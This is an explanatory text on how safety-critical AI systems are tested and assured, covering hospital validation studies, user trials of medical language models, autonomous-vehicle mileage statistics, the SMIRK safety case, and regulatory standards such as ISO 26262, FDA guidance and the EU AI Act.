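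Splitting by date is a harder test than splitting at random. A hospital might train a model on patients from 2022 to 2024 and test it on patients from 2025, after buying a new scanner. If performance falls, the model depends on something that changed. But the test won't reveal a shortcut that works as well in 2025 as it did before, such as relying on the hospital's own metal markers.

External validation removes that advantage if the other hospital uses different markers. A good result at one other hospital is still weak evidence of how the model will perform at a third. Developers with data from many hospitals can learn more by training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for every hospital. Collins and colleagues call this internal-external validation.

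Suppose the AUROCs at ten hospitals average 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.84. But the AUROC at an eleventh hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.92. Adding hospitals would narrow the confidence interval much more than the range for a new hospital, because the latter reflects real differences between hospitals.

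### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the model has only the data available when staff would need its answer. If a laboratory result usually reaches the record two hours late, the model runs without it, whereas archived data would include it. The hospital also learns how many alarms each ward would get on an ordinary night shift. Mass General Brigham tested its sepsis model this way.

In a silent trial, nobody sees the alarms, so they cannot change anyone's treatment and the outcomes are a fair test of the predictions. For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether nurses would trust the alarms or doctors would treat anyone sooner.

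### Why users must be in the test

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, is an early example of what a test without users can miss. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes, and getting a specialist's reading of an eye photograph could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review.

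For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of their images as too poor to grade. Those patients had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. Slow internet connections also delayed results. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

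*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review rejected images alongside patients' records, which spared some patients an unnecessary trip.

A measure of how accurately the model read the images would not have revealed these problems. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme, the system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports that between 8% and 39% of images in Thailand were rejected, so a clinic planning its staffing would have needed to know the rejection rate as well as the accuracy. The model remained in use, and Google now counts more than 600,000 screenings.

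Language models leave even more to the user, who has to decide what to tell them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios of everyday illness and asked them to name the possible conditions and choose one of five courses of action, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

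They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a language model chose the right action about as often as people with one, but they had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

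The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users then had trouble picking out the good suggestions. About a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with only 39% of those in users' final answers. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

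The comparison with the model alone is somewhat unfair, because the model received a complete description written by doctors. The participants were also imagining an illness, and the models date from 2024, so newer ones may ask better questions. But the study also found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients could have predicted the result. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of their users did well on the matching scenario. The simulated patients behaved too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never, and their success in naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people.

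A result with one group of users may not apply to another. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those given a language model got 77.5% of the top diagnoses right, against 32.4% for those without one. Medical students may know better which symptoms to report and which suggestions to reject, though the cases and models also differed between the two studies. A developer should therefore recruit test participants from the users named in the system's intended use.

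### Randomised trials on outcomes

Bean and colleagues measured decisions rather than health. To find out whether a system makes patients healthier, researchers randomly assign patients, doctors or whole wards to a group with the system or a group without it, then compare the patients' outcomes. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of before-and-after studies such as the one on the COMPOSER sepsis model, in which other improvements in care could have lowered the death rate.

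A trial's results also include people who were given the system but did not use it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) reviews a trial of two tools that draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. One reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5%, and the other had no significant effect. Physicians assigned a tool used it in only about a third of visits, which a test of the notes' accuracy would not have shown.

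Trials that measure deaths need many patients. Suppose that 15% of septic patients die and an alarm reduces this to 13%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 4,700 septic patients in each group, and more if it assigns whole hospitals to groups instead of individual patients. By the time the trial ends, the supplier may have released another version of the alarm.

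### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can detect changes that happen after all the earlier tests are over. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that new equipment or a change in the patients can cause drift, a gradual or sudden loss of performance, even at the hospital that supplied the training data.

A small hospital will be slow to notice drift in accuracy. If an alarm's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, the hospital needs about 110 true cases for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At 100 cases a year, that takes more than a year. The hospital also has to look for cases among patients the alarm did not flag, because those are the cases it missed.

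Tracking the weekly number of alarms and the share of missing inputs requires no labels and can reveal a broken data feed within days. But a rise in alarms may only mean that more people are ill, so hospitals should check a sample of outcomes as well as tracking these figures. They should also record which software version produced each output, so that staff can tell whether a decline in performance began with an update.

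### Driving tests, from replayed logs to driverless roads

Developers of automated cars can start with replayed logs, feeding sensor data from earlier drives to new software and checking what it detects and plans. This works well for counting missed pedestrians and, like a random split, is easy to repeat. It works less well for testing driving decisions. If the new software would have braked earlier than the recorded car did, the recording no longer shows what its sensors would have seen or how the driver behind would have reacted.

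In simulation, the scene can respond to the car, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated sensors and road users are. On a closed track, engineers test a real car and can use dummy pedestrians. This exposes physical faults, such as a stopping distance longer than the value used in the software. But engineers choose the situations, so a track test will not reveal a hazard that nobody thought of.

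Supervised driving on public roads adds real traffic, with a trained operator ready to take over. When the operator intervenes, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed. Developers have to estimate this afterwards, as *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) describes. Only driverless operation shows how the complete service performs, including its remote staff and its passengers' behaviour, but it exposes the public to any remaining faults.

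Driverless fleets have no close equivalent of a randomised trial. Researchers instead compare the fleets' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, and have to adjust for differences in where each group drives.

### The mileage needed for rare harm

A death-free record is weak evidence unless it is very long. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of causing harm. The chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

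(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the upper bound is approximately

p ≈ 3/n.

The statistical rule of three implies that if 300 patients use a system without serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 1%.

Kalra and Paddock applied the exact formula to driving. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the result would show only that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that stronger claims would take much longer to support.

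| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it matches human drivers | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

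A single death raises the first requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the larger estimates because they use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The inaccuracy makes little difference to the estimate of 11 billion miles, over which the fleet would have about 100 deaths, but it matters for a much safer fleet. If the true death rate were 80% below that of human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give about 180 million miles. That cannot be enough, because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

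Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the first row. But its public crash rates combine deaths and serious injuries, so they do not give the number of deaths. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for city streets, since it includes motorcycles, lorries and rural highways.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so their rate is easier to measure. Waymo reports that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This is good evidence that the cars are safer in the cities where they have driven most. It is only indirect evidence of a lower death rate, because the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ between automated and human driving.

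### Why new software or a new city weakens the count

The rule of three assumes that the probability of harm is the same in every trial. A software update can change that probability across the whole fleet at once, as Waymo's August 2025 release did around school buses. Miles driven with older versions count as evidence about the new one only if the developer can show that the update did not worsen the relevant behaviour.

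Restarting the mileage count for each software release is seldom practical. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was covering about four million miles a week that spring. At that rate, a single release would need well over a year to cover 275 million miles. Waymo uses other evidence to approve each release before putting it on the road.

Crash rates differ between cities, so a safety record from one city may not hold in another. On the streets in Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 0.10 crashes with serious injuries per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. In the Atlanta area, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without such a crash. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate there at 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore does not show that the cars are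 safer than human drivers there. Results from other cities make that more likely, provided Atlanta has no unusual hazard.

The miles a fleet drives are not fully independent, because a power cut or flood can cause the same failure in many cars at once. If a fleet has not yet been through such an event, its mileage is weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent miles would be.

### What simulation can and cannot add

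The rate of harm per mile is a sum over situations:

harm per mile = Σ (encounters per mile) × (probability of harm per encounter).

Simulation can help with the second factor. A car may meet a particular hazard once in a million miles on the road, but a simulator can present it 10,000 times in a night with different speeds, lighting and positions. Developers can also run the old and new software on identical scenes to see even small differences between releases. Testing on a good library of school-bus scenes might have revealed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release.

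How often a car meets a given situation has to be measured on real roads. Suppose a fleet meets a stopped school bus every 5,000 miles, and in simulation the car passes the bus illegally once in every 1,000 encounters. Together, these rates give an estimate of one violation per five million miles. If the true failure rate is one in 100 because real children and drivers behave less predictably than simulated ones, violations will be ten times as common as estimated.

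A simulator that leaves out police traffic breaks would not show how a car handles them, even after a billion miles. Simulated miles therefore cannot simply count towards the 275 million. Developers can make simulation results more credible by using the simulator to predict the results of track and road tests before running them, then checking how often it was right. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation and scenario tests as supplements to road driving, but expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars reach the public.

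### How often developers run the stronger tests

Most medical AI devices reach the market without public evidence from the stronger tests. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
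|---|---|---|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication of the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial mainly measuring outcomes such as death, serious illness or daily functioning | 3 | 0.2% |

Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the registered trials. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for health outcomes, and nine had fewer than 100 participants.

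The title overstates what the search could establish. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's own device summaries and searched for publications by device name, so they could have missed a trial that a hospital ran after authorisation or one that described the software under another name. The true number is probably higher than three, but it would have to be many times higher to change the general conclusion. Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. Software that measures the volume of an organ, for example, may need only a good test of its measurements.

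Windecker and colleagues looked for any clinical testing of 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. The summaries for 505 devices (55.9%) reported a clinical performance study, and 218 stated that there had been none. Only 12 of the 505 studies (2.4%) were randomised, and another 41 were prospective, meaning researchers planned the study before collecting the data. About half of the summaries did not give the study design, so both counts could be too low.

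By then, manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 14 months of authorisation. Only 30% of the recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. This does not show that clinical studies prevent recalls, because the recalled devices were also more likely to include hardware (two-thirds did, compared with a quarter of the others). A faulty component can cause a recall however well the software performs.

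Research models have a similar record. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict how intensive care patients with sepsis will fare. Of these, 27 included external validation and three included a prospective test.

### External validation or repeated local validation

Researchers disagree about where limited testing effort should go. Some want developers to validate each model at many outside hospitals before selling it. Others want each hospital to test the model on its own patients before using it, and regularly afterward.

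The main argument for local testing is that results vary considerably between hospitals. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, needed a different alarm threshold in each of four health systems. An external result also becomes out of date when a hospital's patients or equipment change. And if each hospital retrains the model, outsiders can validate the training procedure but not the model each one will run.

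Supporters of external validation can reply that local tests are worst at detecting shortcuts tied to the hospital itself, and that a small hospital may have too few cases to detect even a serious fault. Collins and colleagues recommend both external validation and monitoring after release, which suggests the disagreement is mostly about priorities.

Cost is an objection to both approaches, especially to randomised trials. Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, accept that hospitals cannot afford a full trial of every new version of a model, and propose reusing patient data from earlier trials. Suppose researchers have tested an older model by randomly giving extra scans to some of the women it flagged as high-risk. A new model will flag many of the same women. The researchers can reuse the results for women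 both models flag, and recruit new participants mainly from those only the new model flags.

Across 130,712 mammograms, an older cancer model had flagged 46.6% of the examinations that a newer cancer model ranked in the riskiest 5%. In a simulated series of screening trials, reuse reduced recruitment by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million. The saving depends on the models having the same purpose. An older model trained to assess breast density had flagged only 2.5% of the newer model's high-risk group.

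Reusing results from an earlier trial is valid only if the patients, the treatment, the definition of the outcome and the doctors' willingness to follow the model are similar in both trials. Reuse therefore suits a software update better than a change of population or treatment.

Routine local checks can cost much less than a trial. After an update, a hospital can run the new version silently for a few weeks, compare its alarms with those of the old version, and have doctors review only a sample of the patients on whom the two disagree. A hospital with few cases will still have to rely on external studies or pool its results with similar hospitals to measure accuracy. Its own tests can show whether the inputs arrive on time, how many alarms staff will face and whether staff respond to them.

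## Safety cases, technical standards and legal requirements

No single test shows that a system is safe enough to use, so engineers combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, evidence is a test result or other record that supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. Aerospace, rail and nuclear engineers used safety cases long before machine learning. Technical standards now describe what a safety case for a learned component should cover, and some laws require developers to tell users about a system's limits.

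### A safety case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An anomaly filter then checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the network finds a pedestrian and the filter accepts the image.

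The top claim is that the detector meets its safety requirements in this context, which is a single-lane country road on a clear day, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. In a simplified version of the argument, three smaller claims support the top one.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the stated conditions | 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures at varied speeds, angles and distances | The final test used only three of the figures |
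| The detector finds pedestrians | It missed 0.2% within 50 metres, against a limit of 7% | It missed 16% of those partly out of view |
| The filter prevents needless braking | False detections fell from 0.21% to 0.015% of images, against a limit of 0.1% | The filter also rejected real pedestrians |

The last and most serious doubt concerns missed pedestrians. With the filter on, the number of images in which the system missed a pedestrian within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927. This was only 3.2% of images, so the system passed. But over nine in ten of the additional misses involved one figure, a male road worker, whom the system missed in 54 images without the filter and in 2,600 with it. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the filter probably treated his work clothes as unfamiliar.

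SMIRK still avoided the worker in all four main braking scenarios that included him, because it can brake on any frame in which it recognises him. Four scenarios are too few to rule out a fault that affects about 4% of images. Borg and colleagues' log of known weaknesses includes partly hidden pedestrians and distant children but not the road worker.

The paper also gives two different limits for one requirement. The written requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive frames in at most 1% of sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the filter on, the system missed pedestrians this often in 2.3% of sequences, which the paper counts as a pass under the 3% limit. One of the limits may be a misprint, but if 1% is correct, the system failed the requirement.

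In tests of the whole system, the car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. The top claim concerns only the detector, so these collisions don't contradict it. To make a safety case for the whole car, the developers would have to explain why the collisions are acceptable or change the system.

### How AMLAS builds the argument

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a University of York method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, illustrated here with SMIRK.

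1. **Scope.** Developers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and decide what the learned component must do about them. For SMIRK, the hazards were missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason. A driver can often correct a miss by braking, but has no chance to counteract sudden needless braking.
2. **Requirements.** They turn "identify pedestrians" into measurable limits, such as the share of pedestrians missed and the error in their estimated position.
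3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain and create separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and check it on the internal test set.
5. **Verification.** They test it on data that had no influence on training. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not developed the model led this stage.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the full system and test it in the stated conditions.

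The first stage defines the top claim, and each later stage adds a written argument to support it. If a test fails, the developers return to an earlier stage and may have to collect new data or revise a requirement. The method required 34 documents, datasets and other items even for SMIRK's very simple road.

AMLAS helps a reviewer trace a hazard to the data. If the car must not hit road workers, there should be a requirement to detect them, images of them in the training set and a separate result for them in the final test. SMIRK had the final test but no road workers in its training set.

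The method covers only the learned component. It assumes that the safety requirements given to that component are correct, which has to be shown in the safety case for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for supervised models that are trained before release, so it fits poorly with models that keep adapting during use.

### Why older software standards fit learned components badly

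*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that people write software by programming. Engineers divide each safety requirement into smaller ones until they can match every requirement to a piece of code and a test, which is called traceability. In *Traceability and Deep Learning*, Borg, Englund and Durán (2017) describe the difficulty of doing this when a requirement is implemented by a neural network. An engineer can identify the line of code that starts braking when a collision is less than four seconds away, but not the weights that recognise a road worker.

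*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) traces the problem to the use of a training set in place of a specification. A training set is always incomplete, and nobody can write a full definition of what a pedestrian looks like. Developers can write partial rules, however, so the software could reject any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. They can also trace requirements to data instead of code, as in AMLAS. But inspecting a network's internal structure gives little lasting assurance, because retraining on slightly different data can change that structure arbitrarily.

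Some of the 75 software techniques listed in Part 6 of ISO 26262 still work for machine learning. Engineers can test a neural network at the limits of its input range, for example, just as they would test a program. Other techniques need adapting, and a few are meaningless for a trained model, such as a rule against using the same variable name twice.

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, but a learned system can cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned. SMIRK's filter worked as designed when it rejected images of the road worker, because they differed from its training data. Salay and colleagues give the example of a driver who trusts automated steering too much and stops watching the road.

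### What the road vehicle standards cover

Four standards now divide up these problems. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken radar cable or a programming error. Developers grade each hazard from A to D, and a higher grade calls for stricter methods. At grade D, for instance, the standard highly recommends independent parallel systems. The current edition dates from 2018. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, a working group has drafted a replacement for at least one part. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition would adapt the software requirements to machine learning and would not appear before 2027.

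ISO 21448, *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers harm caused by a system that performs inadequately even though no part has failed. Developers test known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. Under this process, the rejection of the road worker would become a known hazard that the SMIRK team would have to fix or justify. The 2022 edition remains current, but ISO had a revision at the working-draft stage in July 2026.

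ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI elements in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It has chapters on assurance arguments, datasets, validation and measures during operation, including retraining and re-approval. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning risks among the standards they compared, and note that its list of safety-related properties includes bias and fairness. It gives general principles without detailing particular methods, such as deep neural networks. ISO already plans to revise it.

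UL 4600 covers safety cases for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, so it would not apply to SMIRK, which assists a driver. The third edition added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says that the standard gives criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe its form. The standard also lists topics for developers to consider, but UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) says that these lists are not exhaustive and that meeting the requirements may not be enough for an acceptable safety case.

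*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for higher levels of automation and recommends supplementing them with UL 4600 and a newer ISO standard on automated driving.

### Aviation guidance is still in draft

Aircraft software standards also rely on tracing requirements to code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing a framework for learned components. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* lists the framework's four parts as trustworthiness analysis, learning assurance, explainability and mitigation of the remaining risk. Learning assurance serves a similar purpose to the middle stages of AMLAS.

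In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for AI (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, according to Unmanned Airspace. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. In September 2026 EASA was still moving towards those requirements (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

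EASA (2026) also sought comments until 12 August 2026 on a concept paper that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations that can run without a human user present. Industry groups are writing ED-324, a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

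These delays matter more in aviation than they would on American roads. An aircraft manufacturer needs approval before a design enters service, so it must agree with the regulator on what counts as enough evidence. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls such as those involving Waymo.

### FDA guidance and approved plans for updates

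In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on medical devices that include AI. It recommends that manufacturers describe the intended users and setting, the data used for training and testing, performance in relevant patient groups, and any plan for monitoring after release. It also recommends that the labelling explain known limitations. FDA guidance is not legally binding, even in its final form, but manufacturers who ignore it risk delays and requests for more evidence.

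A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. This discourages manufacturers from retraining a model, even to correct a fault. Congress addressed the problem in December 2022 by allowing the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which specifies updates in advance. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

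A plan has three parts. For software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, they might look like this:

- The description of changes states that the manufacturer will retrain the model on images from new scanner types.
- The modification protocol specifies the new data, the training procedure and the tests. It might require at least 90% sensitivity on every scanner type and, separately, in patients who don't yet have a chest tube.
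- The impact assessment considers what could go wrong, such as worse performance on older scanners, and how the manufacturer will prevent it.

The plan allows the manufacturer to release the retrained model without another submission, but only if the model passes. Extending the software from adults to children would normally need a new review, because the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

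The plan protects patients only if its tests remain informative. If the manufacturer reuses one test set for every update, later models may pass without having improved. Testing each update on an independent set of new cases would reduce this risk but cost more.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. It imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices that need outside approval. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, but the Act does not set a minimum accuracy. If a system keeps learning, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's future inputs, a feedback loop similar to the one in the ECMO example.

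Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions for use that state the intended purpose, the accuracy and how the provider measured it, and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create a risk. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give performance for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used. The provider of a sepsis alarm classified as high-risk must therefore give a hospital an accuracy figure, but may not have measured it on patients like the hospital's own.

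The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through rules for those sectors. EASA describes its specifications as a response to these requirements.

The duties for most high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026, and those for products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The following month it proposed regulating medical AI mainly through medical device law. Manufacturers should therefore check the current text of the regulation before planning around these dates.

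### Information about predictive tools in US health records

A separate American rule covers predictive tools that companies supply as part of certified health record software, whether or not the FDA has reviewed them. Since January 2025, the companies have had to let users see 31 items of information about each tool. These include its intended patients, uses to avoid, known limitations, the make-up of its training data, and measures of validity and fairness.

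The rule requires disclosure but not testing. If a tool has had no external validation, the company can say that the information is unavailable. A hospital then at least knows that it must test the tool itself. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider reduction in regulation, so hospitals may do better to write them into their contracts.

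### Five points of comparison

The table compares the four documents that deal most directly with AI in products and health records.

| | ISO/PAS 8800 | FDA guidance | EU AI Act | US health records rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | Inputs that the AI must handle | Intended use, users and setting | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Intended use and uses to avoid |
| Data | Requirements and checks for each dataset | Sources and representativeness | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Description of the training data |
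| Performance by subgroup | Bias and fairness as safety-related properties | Results for relevant patient groups | Results for specific groups, where appropriate | Measures of fairness |
| Change after release | Retraining, revalidation and re-approval | Approved plan or new review | New assessment of major changes not specified in advance | Schedule for updates and monitoring |
| Duty to disclose limits | Guidance on safe operation | Recommended labelling | Compulsory instructions for use | Compulsory information for users |

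None of the four sets a minimum performance for every subgroup. If SMIRK were a real product, its developers could report the result for the road worker, call it acceptable and leave the filter unchanged. ISO 26262 gives even less guidance on training data and subgroups, because it was written for software that is programmed rather than trained.

A safety case usually describes a system's limits to an assessor or regulator, while the instructions required by the AI Act describe them to the organisation using the system. Pedestrians receive neither document, so the assessor's judgement matters more on the road.

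Rules about updates work only if the developer controls the model. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model. The developers of these applications can't specify changes to the model in advance or be sure of keeping the approved version in use.

### Goals or fixed rules

A prescriptive rule specifies which methods or tests to use, while a goal-based rule, such as UL 4600, specifies what developers must show and lets them choose the evidence. Goal-based rules remain applicable longer as technology changes. For example, some of the techniques in ISO 26262 make no sense for a neural network, but the goal of controlling a hazard applies to any technology. A goal-based rule also requires developers to look for the hazards specific to their system, which a fixed list may omit.

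Developers writing a safety case can choose an easy target. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93% accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that it worked in their simulation, but this does not show how many missed pedestrians would be acceptable on a real road. Fixed tests are also simpler to check and make products easier to compare. Regulators would do best to combine the two approaches, with compulsory tests for well-known hazards, such as stopped school buses, and a safety case for the rest.

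### Confirmation bias and its remedies

People trying to show that a system is safe may notice supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has since argued that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

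Independent review, the usual remedy, may not be enough on its own. Engineers who had not developed SMIRK's model led its verification and concluded that it met every requirement, although their results showed the sharp rise in how often it missed the road worker. They were checking whether the system met its limits, which did not require them to explain such a rise.

A stronger remedy is to have reviewers try to refute the safety case. They write down specific reasons, often called defeaters, why a claim might be false, and the developers must answer each one with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Developers should also set the pass thresholds before testing, which would have exposed the conflict between SMIRK's 1% and 3% limits.

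For SMIRK, one defeater would be that the filter may reject people in unfamiliar clothes. To answer it, the developers could test many more kinds of clothing and retrain the filter where it fails. Until then, they could exclude roads with roadworks from the system's operating conditions.

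## What a limitations statement should contain

A limitations statement is the part of a paper, label or model document that explains where the claims or the system may fail. In safety-critical use, it should give readers enough detail to decide where not to use the system. The SMIRK developers' log of known weaknesses did not mention the road worker their system often failed to recognise, so an engineer relying on that log would not have known to keep the car away from roadworks.

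### What counts as a limitation

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) defines limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. This definition suits a research paper, but a hospital or taxi operator also needs to know about weaknesses in the system itself. In safety-critical use, a limitation is therefore a specific weakness in the evidence or the system that makes a claim less certain or a failure more likely.

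Authors often put other kinds of statement under the same heading. The table illustrates the differences with an invented sepsis alarm that works poorly for patients on dialysis.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Limitation | The alarm caught only 16 of 40 septic patients on dialysis |
| Assumption | Blood results relate to sepsis in the same way whether or not a patient is on dialysis |
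| Scope restriction | The alarm is for adults who are not on dialysis |
| Hazard | A septic patient sets off no alarm, so staff start treatment too late |
| Warning | Do not take a low score as reassurance in a patient on dialysis |
| Future work | The developers will test the alarm on 500 more septic patients on dialysis |

An assumption creates a limitation if the results depend on it and it may be false when the method is used. Having too few patients can also limit a study, so it is too narrow to define limitations only as what happens "when the assumptions are removed", as one theorist interviewed by Smith and colleagues did.

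A scope restriction records a decision about use, but doesn't by itself show whether the alarm failed in dialysis patients or was never tested on them. Staff can't judge how much a warning matters without knowing the limitation behind it. Plans for future work don't help current patients.

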